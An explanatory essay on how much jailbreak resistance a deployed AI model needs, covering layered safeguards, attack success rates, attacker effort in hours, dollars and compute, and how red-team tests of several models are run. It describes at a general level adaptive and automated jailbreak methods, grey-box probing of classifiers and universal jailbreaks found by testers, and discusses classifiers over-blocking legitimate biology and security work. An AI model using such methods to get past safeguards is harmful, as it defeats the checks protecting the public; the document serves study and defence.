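# Who decides how much adversarial robustness is enough for a deployed AI model

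## Why no deployed model is fully robust and someone must choose a level

The adversarial robustness of an AI model is its resistance to people who try to make it help with something harmful, such as breaking into computers or making a weapon. No developer has shown that a widely used model resists every such attempt. A company deciding whether to release a capable new model therefore expects some attacks to succeed. It can release the model anyway, release it only to some people or with some abilities switched off, or wait until the defences improve.

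Two American companies faced this decision in the summer of 2026. On June 9, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5, which has heavy restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, to the general public. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those restrictions. In the launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that some ways around the restrictions would probably remain.

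On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its coming model Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). When Astra came out on September 3, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Neither company ended up with a perfect defence, so each settled on a level that it judged high enough.

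### Jailbreaks and the layers meant to stop them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. As a harmless example, a public library's chatbot might be allowed to discuss any novel on the shelves but never to give away an ending. A reader who finds a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal an ending has jailbroken it.

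Providers combine several kinds of safeguard. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. In the library example, access control means that readers need a card before they can ask anything, and safety training teaches the chatbot to refuse requests for spoilers. A classifier is a second, smaller program that checks questions and answers and blocks those that look like spoilers. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, the system passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user. In offline monitoring, a librarian reviews the logs the next morning and cancels cards if necessary. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to allow this kind of review.

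Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. In practice the misses are likely to be related, since a disguised attack that fools the model may also fool the classifier, so the true figure lies somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten.

The layers depend on the provider running the model on its own computers, so the question of how much robustness is enough mainly concerns models that people reach through a provider's service. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the other safeguards. The developer cannot repair those copies because it does not host them.

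Some jailbreaks work on many more requests than others. In the library example, a narrow jailbreak reveals the ending of one novel, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable wording that works for most of the novels on the shelf. Testers define "universal" differently. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, counts an attack as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and an attacker whose jailbreak works for only one step is still blocked at the next.

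### Rates, budgets and attackers who learn

The most common measure of robustness is the attack success rate. Suppose testers ask the library chatbot for 200 endings, try each one three times, and obtain 30. The attack success rate is 15 percent if they divide by the 200 endings, or 5 percent if they divide by the 600 attempts and count one success for each ending obtained. Both figures are legitimate, and a reader who does not know the denominator can easily mistake one for the other.

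The residual jailbreak rate is the share of attacks that still succeed with every safeguard in place. If 30 of 200 endings get past the chatbot's own training and the classifier catches 26 of those, the residual rate is 4 in 200, or 2 percent. Published figures often cover only one safeguard. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, but the residual rate also depends on the classifiers and monitoring around the model.

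Low failure rates also take large tests to detect. If one harmful request in a thousand gets through, a test of 200 requests will show no failures about four times in five. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly ran four families of automated attack against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests.

A rate means little without an attack budget, which is the time, money, queries or computing power the attacker is assumed to have. In the library example, the budget might be ten questions or a free afternoon. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts reports a 100 percent attack success rate for both, though breaking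 the second took ten times the effort.

Headline attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Late in 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7 percent per attempt would produce that result, and an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost always succeed at least once.

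Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from earlier ones. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack in response. For example, a reader who notices which questions the library chatbot blocks can reword the next one. Defences that do well against a fixed list of old attacks can do very badly against adaptive ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat twelve recent defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the original reports had put those defences' failure rates near zero.

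### Why some attacks still get through

The broadest evidence comes from UK AISI, which has studied more than 30 leading systems since late 2023. In its report covering models up to October 2025, AISI says it found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also found one in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's later GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

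Fable 5 is a partial exception. Before its launch, a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) nonetheless calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. This is an unproven forecast based on experience, and a company whose product has just come under attack has an interest in making it, but the record so far supports it.

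The pattern will probably continue because people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, while the model and its classifiers learned to recognise harmful requests from a finite set of examples. Anthropic compares jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, from which no program is immune, and adds that ordinary software flaws are easier to find and patch.

Making models more capable does not by itself make them robust. UK AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a standard science test and their resistance to attack, with differences in capability accounting for about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. It judged that the most important factor was how much effort a company had put into building and testing its defences. Between two systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10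 minutes to more than 7 hours. Because more effort produces more robustness, a developer has to decide how much effort is enough.

### The two errors

Besides costing money, any safeguard can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). For the library chatbot, revealing the murderer in a mystery novel is a false negative, and refusing to say what time the children's story hour ends is a false positive.

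A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks everything above a threshold. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and consider two thresholds with invented but not unrealistic error rates. The strict one catches 95 of the harmful requests and blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 10,000. The looser one catches 80 and blocks 0.2 percent, about 2,000. The looser threshold therefore blocks about 8,000 fewer harmless requests but lets through 15 more harmful ones. Changing the threshold can't improve both numbers, and because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

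Anthropic chose a strict level for Fable 5. It set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch. The safeguards fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, a figure that includes both justified and mistaken blocks. At first, the company blocked nearly all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

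Some fields suffer more from this than others, because the same request can come from someone doing legitimate work or someone planning harm. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. The overlap is even wider in cybersecurity, where defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes for Cisco's security research group Talos that restrictive models are hampering security teams as they respond to live attacks, while their adversaries work without such limits. The complaint comes from an interested party, but the problem is real. A blocked defender may leave a vulnerability open that an attacker then uses, so a false positive can cause the kind of harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

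The trade-off holds only for a given classifier, and a better one can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

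Such improvements take time, and a developer under pressure may be able to adjust only the threshold. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. The company then trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

### Rating a lock by what it costs to break

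Engineers in older branches of security stopped aiming for perfection long ago. A bicycle lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations. A thief who tries one every two seconds will open it within about five and a half hours, and in half that time on average. The lock is breakable but still good enough for a busy street, where someone would notice. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. They ask whether an attacker with a realistic budget could manage that effort, and whether the prize would be worth it.

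Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models in the same way. They think defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, but should not expect to make them impossible. Developers have begun to describe their aims in similar terms. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. FAR.AI goes further and puts a dollar figure on each model's "price to break".

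The analogy is useful but inexact. The cipher's work factor comes from arithmetic and from decades of mathematicians failing to find a shortcut. Nobody can calculate a model's work factor from its design, so testers have to attack the model. If an attack succeeds in seven hours, they know that seven hours can be enough, but a failed attack shows only that those testers did not find a way in with the budget they had.

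Once one attacker has discovered a jailbreak, others can copy it. UK AISI's testers got past one system in ten minutes by using a weakness that was already public. However, a provider can monitor its own service and repair it. Anthropic's stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, a safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break may be robust enough if the provider notices the attack in the sixth hour, but not if it takes a month to notice.

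### Who has a say

Several kinds of organisation help choose the level. Depending on their powers, they can measure robustness, advise on it, publish their findings, or block a release.

| Party | Measure | Advise | Publish | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, with full access | Its own staff advise its leaders | Chooses what to disclose | Yes, its own models |
| Hired tester | Yes, with the access the developer grants | Yes, the developer | Often through the developer's documents | No |
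| Independent tester | Yes, usually from outside | Yes, in public | Yes | No |
| Government tester | Yes, often by agreement | Yes, developers and ministers | Yes, in part | Not by itself |
| Regulator | Can require evidence | Issues guidance | Can require disclosure | Yes, where the law allows |
| Customer | In its own use | Complains or reports flaws | Yes, unless its contract forbids it | Only its own purchase |

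The developer has the most information and makes the first decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company safety policies, nine of which set conditions for halting a deployment. Each of those nine companies also judges whether its own conditions apply.

Hired testers can tell the developer that it is wrong, but the public may hear of their work only through the developer. SC Media reported that the firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards and failed, but its source was the system card, the developer's own report on the model. An independent tester such as FAR.AI can publish its own results. It publicly ranks competing companies' models, but the ranking has influence only if someone acts on it.

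Government testers work closer to the officials who can restrict a model, but they don't have that authority themselves. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June withdrawal and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong. Another part of the US government issued the order that led to the withdrawal.

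Regulators can compel AI companies to act, but they often know less than the companies do. The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers still have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well the safeguards work.

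Customers can push for either weaker or stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and a customer who keeps running into false positives can switch to a less careful provider. A large buyer could also demand stronger safeguards. FAR.AI suggests that governments make a minimum level of safeguards a condition of public contracts.

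## How attacker effort is measured

A government that wanted its contracts to require a minimum level of safeguards would have to state it in some unit. Testers use at least five: the attack success rate, the number of attempts, hours of expert work, dollars, and computing operations. There is no agreed way to convert one into another, partly because each unit fits a different kind of attacker.

| Unit | What testers count | What the unit leaves out | Attacker it fits best |
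|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of requests or attempts that succeed | What each attempt costs | Someone who runs a fixed set of attacks and stops |
| Number of attempts | Tries up to the first success | Differences in cost between tries | A persistent user with an ordinary account |
| Expert hours | Working time of a skilled tester | Machine time, earlier research, rarity of the skill | A specialist concentrating on one target |
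| Dollars | Spending on labour and computing | Skills and contacts that money can't readily buy | A criminal group with a budget |
| Computing operations | Arithmetic that the models perform during the attack | Human thought, and what a provider charges | Someone running automated attacks on their own machines |

### Small rates and many attempts

A simple formula links the success rate to the number of attempts. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

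1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the library chatbot gives away an ending in 0.1 percent of attempts. A reader who asks ten times has about a 1 percent chance of getting one. The chance rises to about 10 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000, and above 99 percent after 5,000. It reaches 50 percent at attempt 693. For any small success rate p, that point comes after roughly 0.7/p attempts, so a developer who cuts the rate tenfold makes the attacker try about ten times as many times for the same chance.

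The time needed to jailbreak a model depends on how quickly the attacker sends requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking the model and sent over 6,500 requests, or about one every 41 seconds. At a residual jailbreak rate of 0.1 percent, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success, which would take just under eight hours at that pace. A curious reader with ten minutes to spare would be unlikely to succeed, but a determined attacker with a free day would have better than even odds unless the provider noticed the first few hundred attempts and closed the account. A program sending many requests at once might need only minutes.

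Some published attack success rates are reported with the attacker's budget. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original Fable 5, the company built an automated attacker and gave it up to 400 turns with the target model on each short cyber task. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of the tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7. The same Fable 5 result would sound far safer if it were reported per turn, because 5 percent spread over 400 turns is about 0.013 percent.

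### When attempts are not independent

The formula can badly overstate the effect of persistence. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, so 8.5 percent got through. If every request had an 8.5 percent chance of success on each try, ten tries would be enough for 59 percent of the requests. But if the model always answers the same 8.5 percent and never answers the rest, ten tries would achieve no more than one. Testers can't distinguish between these cases by sending each request once. They have to repeat the requests and check whether any that were refused at first later succeed.

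Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared an attack on one open-weight model and tried it on another, Qwen3-8B. The success rate climbed over the first few steps and then levelled off, ending at 15 percent after ten. If each step had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have climbed to 15 percent in nearly a straight line and would pass 80 percent by the hundredth step. The researchers conclude that the attack's quality and the target's robustness set the ceiling, and that more computing would not have raised it. The shape of the curve supports this conclusion, but the experiment ended at ten steps.

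An attacker can also benefit when each attempt depends on the result of the last. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports a 7,826-request test that included attacks that revise themselves after each refusal and attacks that only disguise the request in a fixed way. The self-revising attacks accounted for most of the successes, while the fixed disguises almost always failed. An average over all the attacks therefore understates the danger. If three methods never work and a fourth works 12 percent of the time, the average is 3 percent, but an attacker can choose to use only the fourth.

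A provider can counteract this by making later attempts harder than earlier ones. OpenAI, for instance, treats accounts more conservatively when it assesses them as higher risk. If suspicious requests lead to that assessment, p falls as k rises, and the attacker has to keep finding new accounts. A test with account-level enforcement switched off doesn't measure this effect.

### Hours of expert work

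Time is a useful measure of effort because it includes the thinking between attempts. In UK AISI's best-known result, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two leading systems released in 2024 and 2025. The jailbreak had to make the model comply at a high rate with harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. A publicly known weakness was enough to jailbreak the earlier system, while the later one required a new jailbreak.

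AISI cautions that a model may comply but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't follow, so the time to compliance doesn't measure how long it takes to get a usable weapon.

The 40-fold ratio is less precise than it looks because it rests on one search per system. If the time to find a jailbreak varied as randomly as the wait for a rare event, two equally robust systems would show a ratio of 40 or more in the later one's favour in about one of every 41 comparisons. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially since the public weakness no longer worked on the later system. But repeating the same two tests could easily produce a ratio of 15 or 100.

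In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, broke the times down by type of harm and by provider, though he called hours "a pretty rough metric". Within a single model, his team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold difference. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours, a tenfold difference. In these examples, the time varied more by type of harm than by provider, so a single figure for each model would have hidden most of the variation.

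This is largely because companies put more effort into preventing some harms than others. A classifier that detects biological weapons work, for example, does nothing about fraud. AISI adds that some harmful requests resemble few legitimate ones, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many legitimate users. This unevenness also helps explain why public impressions of robustness conflict. Davies points out that a model can look very robust in its developer's report while people on social media easily get it to write something toxic.

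AISI's trends report used a stricter definition to compare providers, kinds of harm and types of access. The jailbreak had to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would supply it. This matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers less accurate. For example, a reader might persuade the library chatbot to reveal an ending, only for it to name the wrong murderer. A compliance rate would count that as a success even though the answer is useless.

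Two more AISI red-teaming times became public in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, says that the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In June, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 included a statement from AISI about its work on the model's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps. The jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps, but the testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task.

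These results of ten minutes, seven hours, six hours, and two days so far can't be read as a trend. AISI says the time for Fable 5 neither measures the relative robustness of the model's safeguards nor is directly comparable with the institute's other tests, because its testers worked in a compressed period and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. The earlier figures are also hard to compare because they cover different harms. Obtaining hacking tips in six hours is not the same achievement as obtaining answers on biological weapons in seven.

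Davies says his team has responded to each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, so an hour of AISI's testing probably achieves more in 2026 than it did in 2024. If so, a system that still takes seven hours to break is more robust by 2024 standards, and one that now takes less time may not be any weaker.

### Why an expert's hours are not a novice's

AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a jailbreak like the one its expert found. No fixed multiplier is likely to convert an expert's time into a novice's, because a novice who doesn't know which approaches have already failed may never find one that succeeds. But the same person might need little longer than the ten minutes AISI's expert took with a public weakness if someone gave them a finished jailbreak.

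Measured effort depends heavily on when timing starts. AISI's ten minutes exclude the time somebody else spent discovering the weakness. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an attack on a browser-exploitation task to the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, not counting the work of developing the attack against an earlier version. An attacker starting from nothing has to do both stages, while one who inherits the finished attack can skip them until the provider repairs the weakness and the attack has to be adapted again.

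Hours also become a poor measure of effort when attackers use programs. The Star reports that AISI's experts asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, were refused, and then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it answered. An hour counts the same whether the expert sent ten messages or ten thousand. Writing the algorithm takes expert time once, and running it again requires only computing and access fees. The hours spent on a first jailbreak therefore overstate the effort for anyone who already has the program and understate it for anyone who would have to write one.

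Converting attempts into hours also involves guesswork. The bounty figure of about 1,000 hours on Fable 5's cyber safeguards comes from a count of attempts. By June 5 the public part of the programme had received about 100,000, which Anthropic believed to represent "on the order of 1,000 hours", or 36 seconds each. That is plausible for people working by hand, and participants had no access to the interface that would have allowed heavy automation. The same conversion would be meaningless for a scripted attack, because Anthropic's automated attacker can use its 400 turns without human typing, while the same number would take a person about four hours to type.

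### Putting a price on effort

Measuring attacker effort in dollars puts labour and machines on one scale, which helps people compare a threat with a budget. FAR.AI ranks models this way. In its ranking, the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates it at more than $14,000 for the strongest two.

The cost of an attack depends on who carries it out. AISI pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, seven hours at the top salary cost about £560. Few criminals could hire a member of AISI's red team at that price or any other, so the wage cost is a poor measure of how many people could carry out the attack. The cost of an automated attack also falls when computing gets cheaper, even if the model and its safeguards are unchanged.

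### Counting computing operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacker effort in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. This measure doesn't depend on wages or hardware prices. A language model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer.

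For every attempt, the researchers add up the operations used by the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and an automated judge that decides whether the answer is harmful. They also count any extra calculations an attack makes on the target's weights. They can then plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded so far against the average number of operations used per request. Their main summary figure is the number of operations at which that share reaches one half. If the share doesn't reach one half within ten attempts, they record this figure as infinite.

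This method was applied to ten open-weight models from three families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The main test used 200 harmful requests and repeated each set-up ten times. There were three kinds of attack: a high-effort one that normally requires the target's weights, one in which a second model rewrites the request, and a low-effort one that uses ready-made wordings. A second set of 100 requests produced nearly the same rankings.

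Against the final version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights-based attack needed about 504 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, while the ready-made wordings needed about 26 trillion. A test that limits both attacks to ten attempts doesn't account for this roughly 20-fold difference in computation.

More training did not always increase the compute needed to attack a model. Tulu 3 is available at several stages of its training, so the researchers could test each one. After a first round of training on example answers, the low-compute attack took 52 trillion operations. It took 41 trillion after a second round, based on preferences between answers, and 26 trillion after a third, which rewarded correct solutions to checkable problems. A developer would normally release the last version, which took half as much compute to break as the version from the first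 round.

The researchers also compared the small model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Under the low-compute attack, the overall compute required rose from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, but the increase varied by type of harm. In the safety-trained version, reaching the halfway mark took about five times as much compute for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, attackers gained more success per operation than they did against the ordinary version, probably because safety training data cover some harms much more thoroughly than others. Someone who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the training had worked, even though it did little or nothing to deter attackers interested in breaking into computers.

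Extra safety training made the model more vulnerable to the weights-based attack. The safety-trained version reached the halfway mark after 189 trillion operations, while the ordinary version never reached it. The researchers attribute this to the safety training using natural-language requests, which are unlike the text the attack produces.

These effort figures are more useful for comparison than for estimating how much effort would deter an attacker. Even the slowest runs took no more than about ten hours on one graphics card to cover all 200 requests. The models are small by current standards, and the study tested neither closed commercial systems nor attacks designed around a particular defence.

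The judge can also count harmless answers as successes. In one of the paper's own examples, a request about pirating files without getting caught had become, by the tenth attempt, a request for a guide to sharing open-source software, which is legal. The judge still counted the answer as a success. If that happened often, the rewriting attack was less effective than reported, and obtaining something harmful took more effort. The Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 study guarded against such errors by having three judge models vote on every apparent success.

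### How two models can change places

A model with a lower attack success rate can be easier to break if each attempt takes less effort. Suppose one model is attacked by a script that costs a cent per attempt and succeeds 2 percent of the time, while attacks on another succeed 10 percent of the time but each take an expert half an hour to prepare. Breaking the first model takes 50 attempts on average, at a total cost of 50 cents. Breaking the second takes ten attempts on average, which add up to five hours of skilled work.

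The measurements by Ehghaghi and colleagues contain real cases. The figures below are for the cheap attack with ready-made wordings.

| Model | Attack success rate after ten attempts | Trillions of operations to reach half the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, after example answers | 50% | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 67% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 |
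| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 90% | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 22.8 |

Ranked by attack success rate, Qwen3-4B is the fourth safest of the six models and the final Tulu 3 is the fifth. Ranked by the computation an attack requires, Tulu 3 is third and Qwen3-4B is last. Some gaps between models are within the margin of error, but the gap between these two exceeds it on both measures.

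Much of the reversal comes from model size. Tulu 3 has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, so each of its answers takes about twice as many operations, whether or not the model is harder to attack. The same effect inflates the study's comparison of three Qwen2.5 models. The weights-based attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest has about 15 times as many parameters, which accounts for most of the increase. For the less compute-intensive attack, the increase was less than threefold.

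An attacker who runs a copy of the model on their own hardware pays for the extra operations a larger model needs. An attacker who uses a provider's service pays the provider's price per token, which may have little to do with the model's size, so the number of attempts is a better guide to the cost.

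## How red-team tests are run and when they stop

Every figure for attacker effort comes from a red-team test, in which a team attacks the system on its defenders' behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Different test designs can produce very different figures for the same model. Before a release, the developer normally commissions the test because nobody else has the model.

### From commission to launch

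OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, including its flagship model Sol, on July 9, 2026. Four private red-teaming firms had been attacking the models and their safeguards since June 3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). UK AISI also tested the safeguards, and OpenAI ran its own large automated search.

The firms used a private connection that behaved like the public product but revealed more about its defences. They could read the reasoning of the safety monitor, a second model that decides whether to block an answer, and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. AISI had this information too, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. Testers call this grey-box access. An ordinary user has black-box access and sees only the system's answers, while someone with white-box access can inspect everything, including the weights.

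OpenAI asked the firms to focus on universal jailbreaks. It screened each one by checking whether it produced forbidden output on several sample requests, with separate grading criteria for cybersecurity and biology. If a jailbreak passed, OpenAI tried it on longer tests such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, in which a model works through computer-security tasks by itself. OpenAI gave the highest priority to blocking jailbreaks that worked on long tasks like these.

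The automated search shows how this second stage of grading works. It took more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on CyberGym was 83.0 percent with the best jailbreak from the search and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attacker's success rate was still 10 percent. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and repeated the attack, and the rate fell to zero.

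That zero applies to one attack. AISI worked with OpenAI in rounds, reporting jailbreaks and then testing the improved system. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often after only hours of work. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

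OpenAI released the models anyway, arguing that an attacker who gets past one barrier will meet others, including account bans. It also says it mitigated all the private firms' findings before launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how such results reach the people who decide. Staff write an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI doesn't publish because it includes details that could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group draws on this report to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the outside testers who contributed evidence have no vote.

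### Which requests count, and what counts as success

Nobody can test every harmful request, so the result depends on the sample. In OpenAI's biology evaluation, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of severe requests and 97.0 percent of dual-use ones, without help from the classifiers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio used its own set of requests, BioTIER, to test a version with safeguards, which refused only 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse.

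Extra safeguards should have raised the refusal rate, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of requests and how each organisation graded the answers. Neither figure is the true refusal rate. SecureBio noted in an earlier assessment that the answers a model doesn't refuse can vary widely in risk, so the remaining 17.1 percent are not all dangerous failures.

The definition of a successful jailbreak matters just as much. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and then how well the model still performed on security tasks. The four private firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met these criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations for them.

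It makes sense to count a jailbreak only if the model stays competent, but a stricter definition reduces the number of reported jailbreaks even if the safeguards haven't changed. A reader comparing "none found" with an earlier model's result needs to know whether both tests used the same definition.

### The conditions of the test

Skill is the hardest condition to standardise. OpenAI returns to firms that have tested several of its models, because they already know its policies and can build on earlier attacks. A new team might spend its first week catching up. But a firm with a long commercial relationship has more to lose by annoying its client.

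Governments have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as AI companies. The Star reports that many of AISI's staff left multimillion-dollar pay packages at those companies. AISI has £360 million in government backing, but CAISI was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. That limits how many skilled people CAISI can assign to a test and for how long.

Flaws are easier to find when testers know how the safeguards work. A tester who can see which layer blocked a request can work on that layer, while an outsider has to guess. Hours measured with grey-box access therefore tend to understate how long the same attack would take someone without it. Differences in access also complicate the comparison between GPT-5.6 and Astra. The private firms could read the safety monitor's reasoning when testing GPT-5.6, but for Astra, OpenAI mentions only that they received feedback on blocking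 decisions at each stage. If the firms had less information about Astra, their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement.

Account bans have a similar effect. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that OpenAI turned bans off for AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards. Towards the end of the main testing period, a universal jailbreak of the full system required sophisticated techniques, and AISI set off many warnings while developing it. AISI concluded that a real attacker would probably lose the account before finishing. If, for example, the work sets off 500 warnings and the provider bans an account after 20, the attacker needs 25 accounts, which a test without bans wouldn't show.

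Switching bans off is still reasonable when the aim is to find flaws, because testers would otherwise waste time opening new accounts. The developer has to run another test with bans on to learn whether they work.

The tested system may also differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, and this early testing let the company fix problems sooner, but some flaws exist only in the assembled product. When AISI tested the whole product, it found configuration errors that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering any moderation. A test of the classifier alone would have missed these errors.

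### When the testing stops

Most tests end when their budget runs out. 10a Labs spent 20 hours testing Fable 5, and Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 first got access 36 days before its launch. In its accounts of the outside tests of GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI gives no level of confidence that the testers had to reach before stopping.

A rule based on confidence would work differently. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent sure that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the testers need about 3,000 failures in a row, because

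0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

At Trajectory Labs' pace of one request every 41 seconds, 3,000 attempts would take about 34 hours. That is feasible, but the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested, and after a single success the developer would have to start again or accept a higher attack success rate.

After a patch, the testers face a different system, so their earlier failed attempts no longer count towards the 3,000. A developer that keeps patching until the week of the launch has little evidence about the version it releases, even after months of testing.

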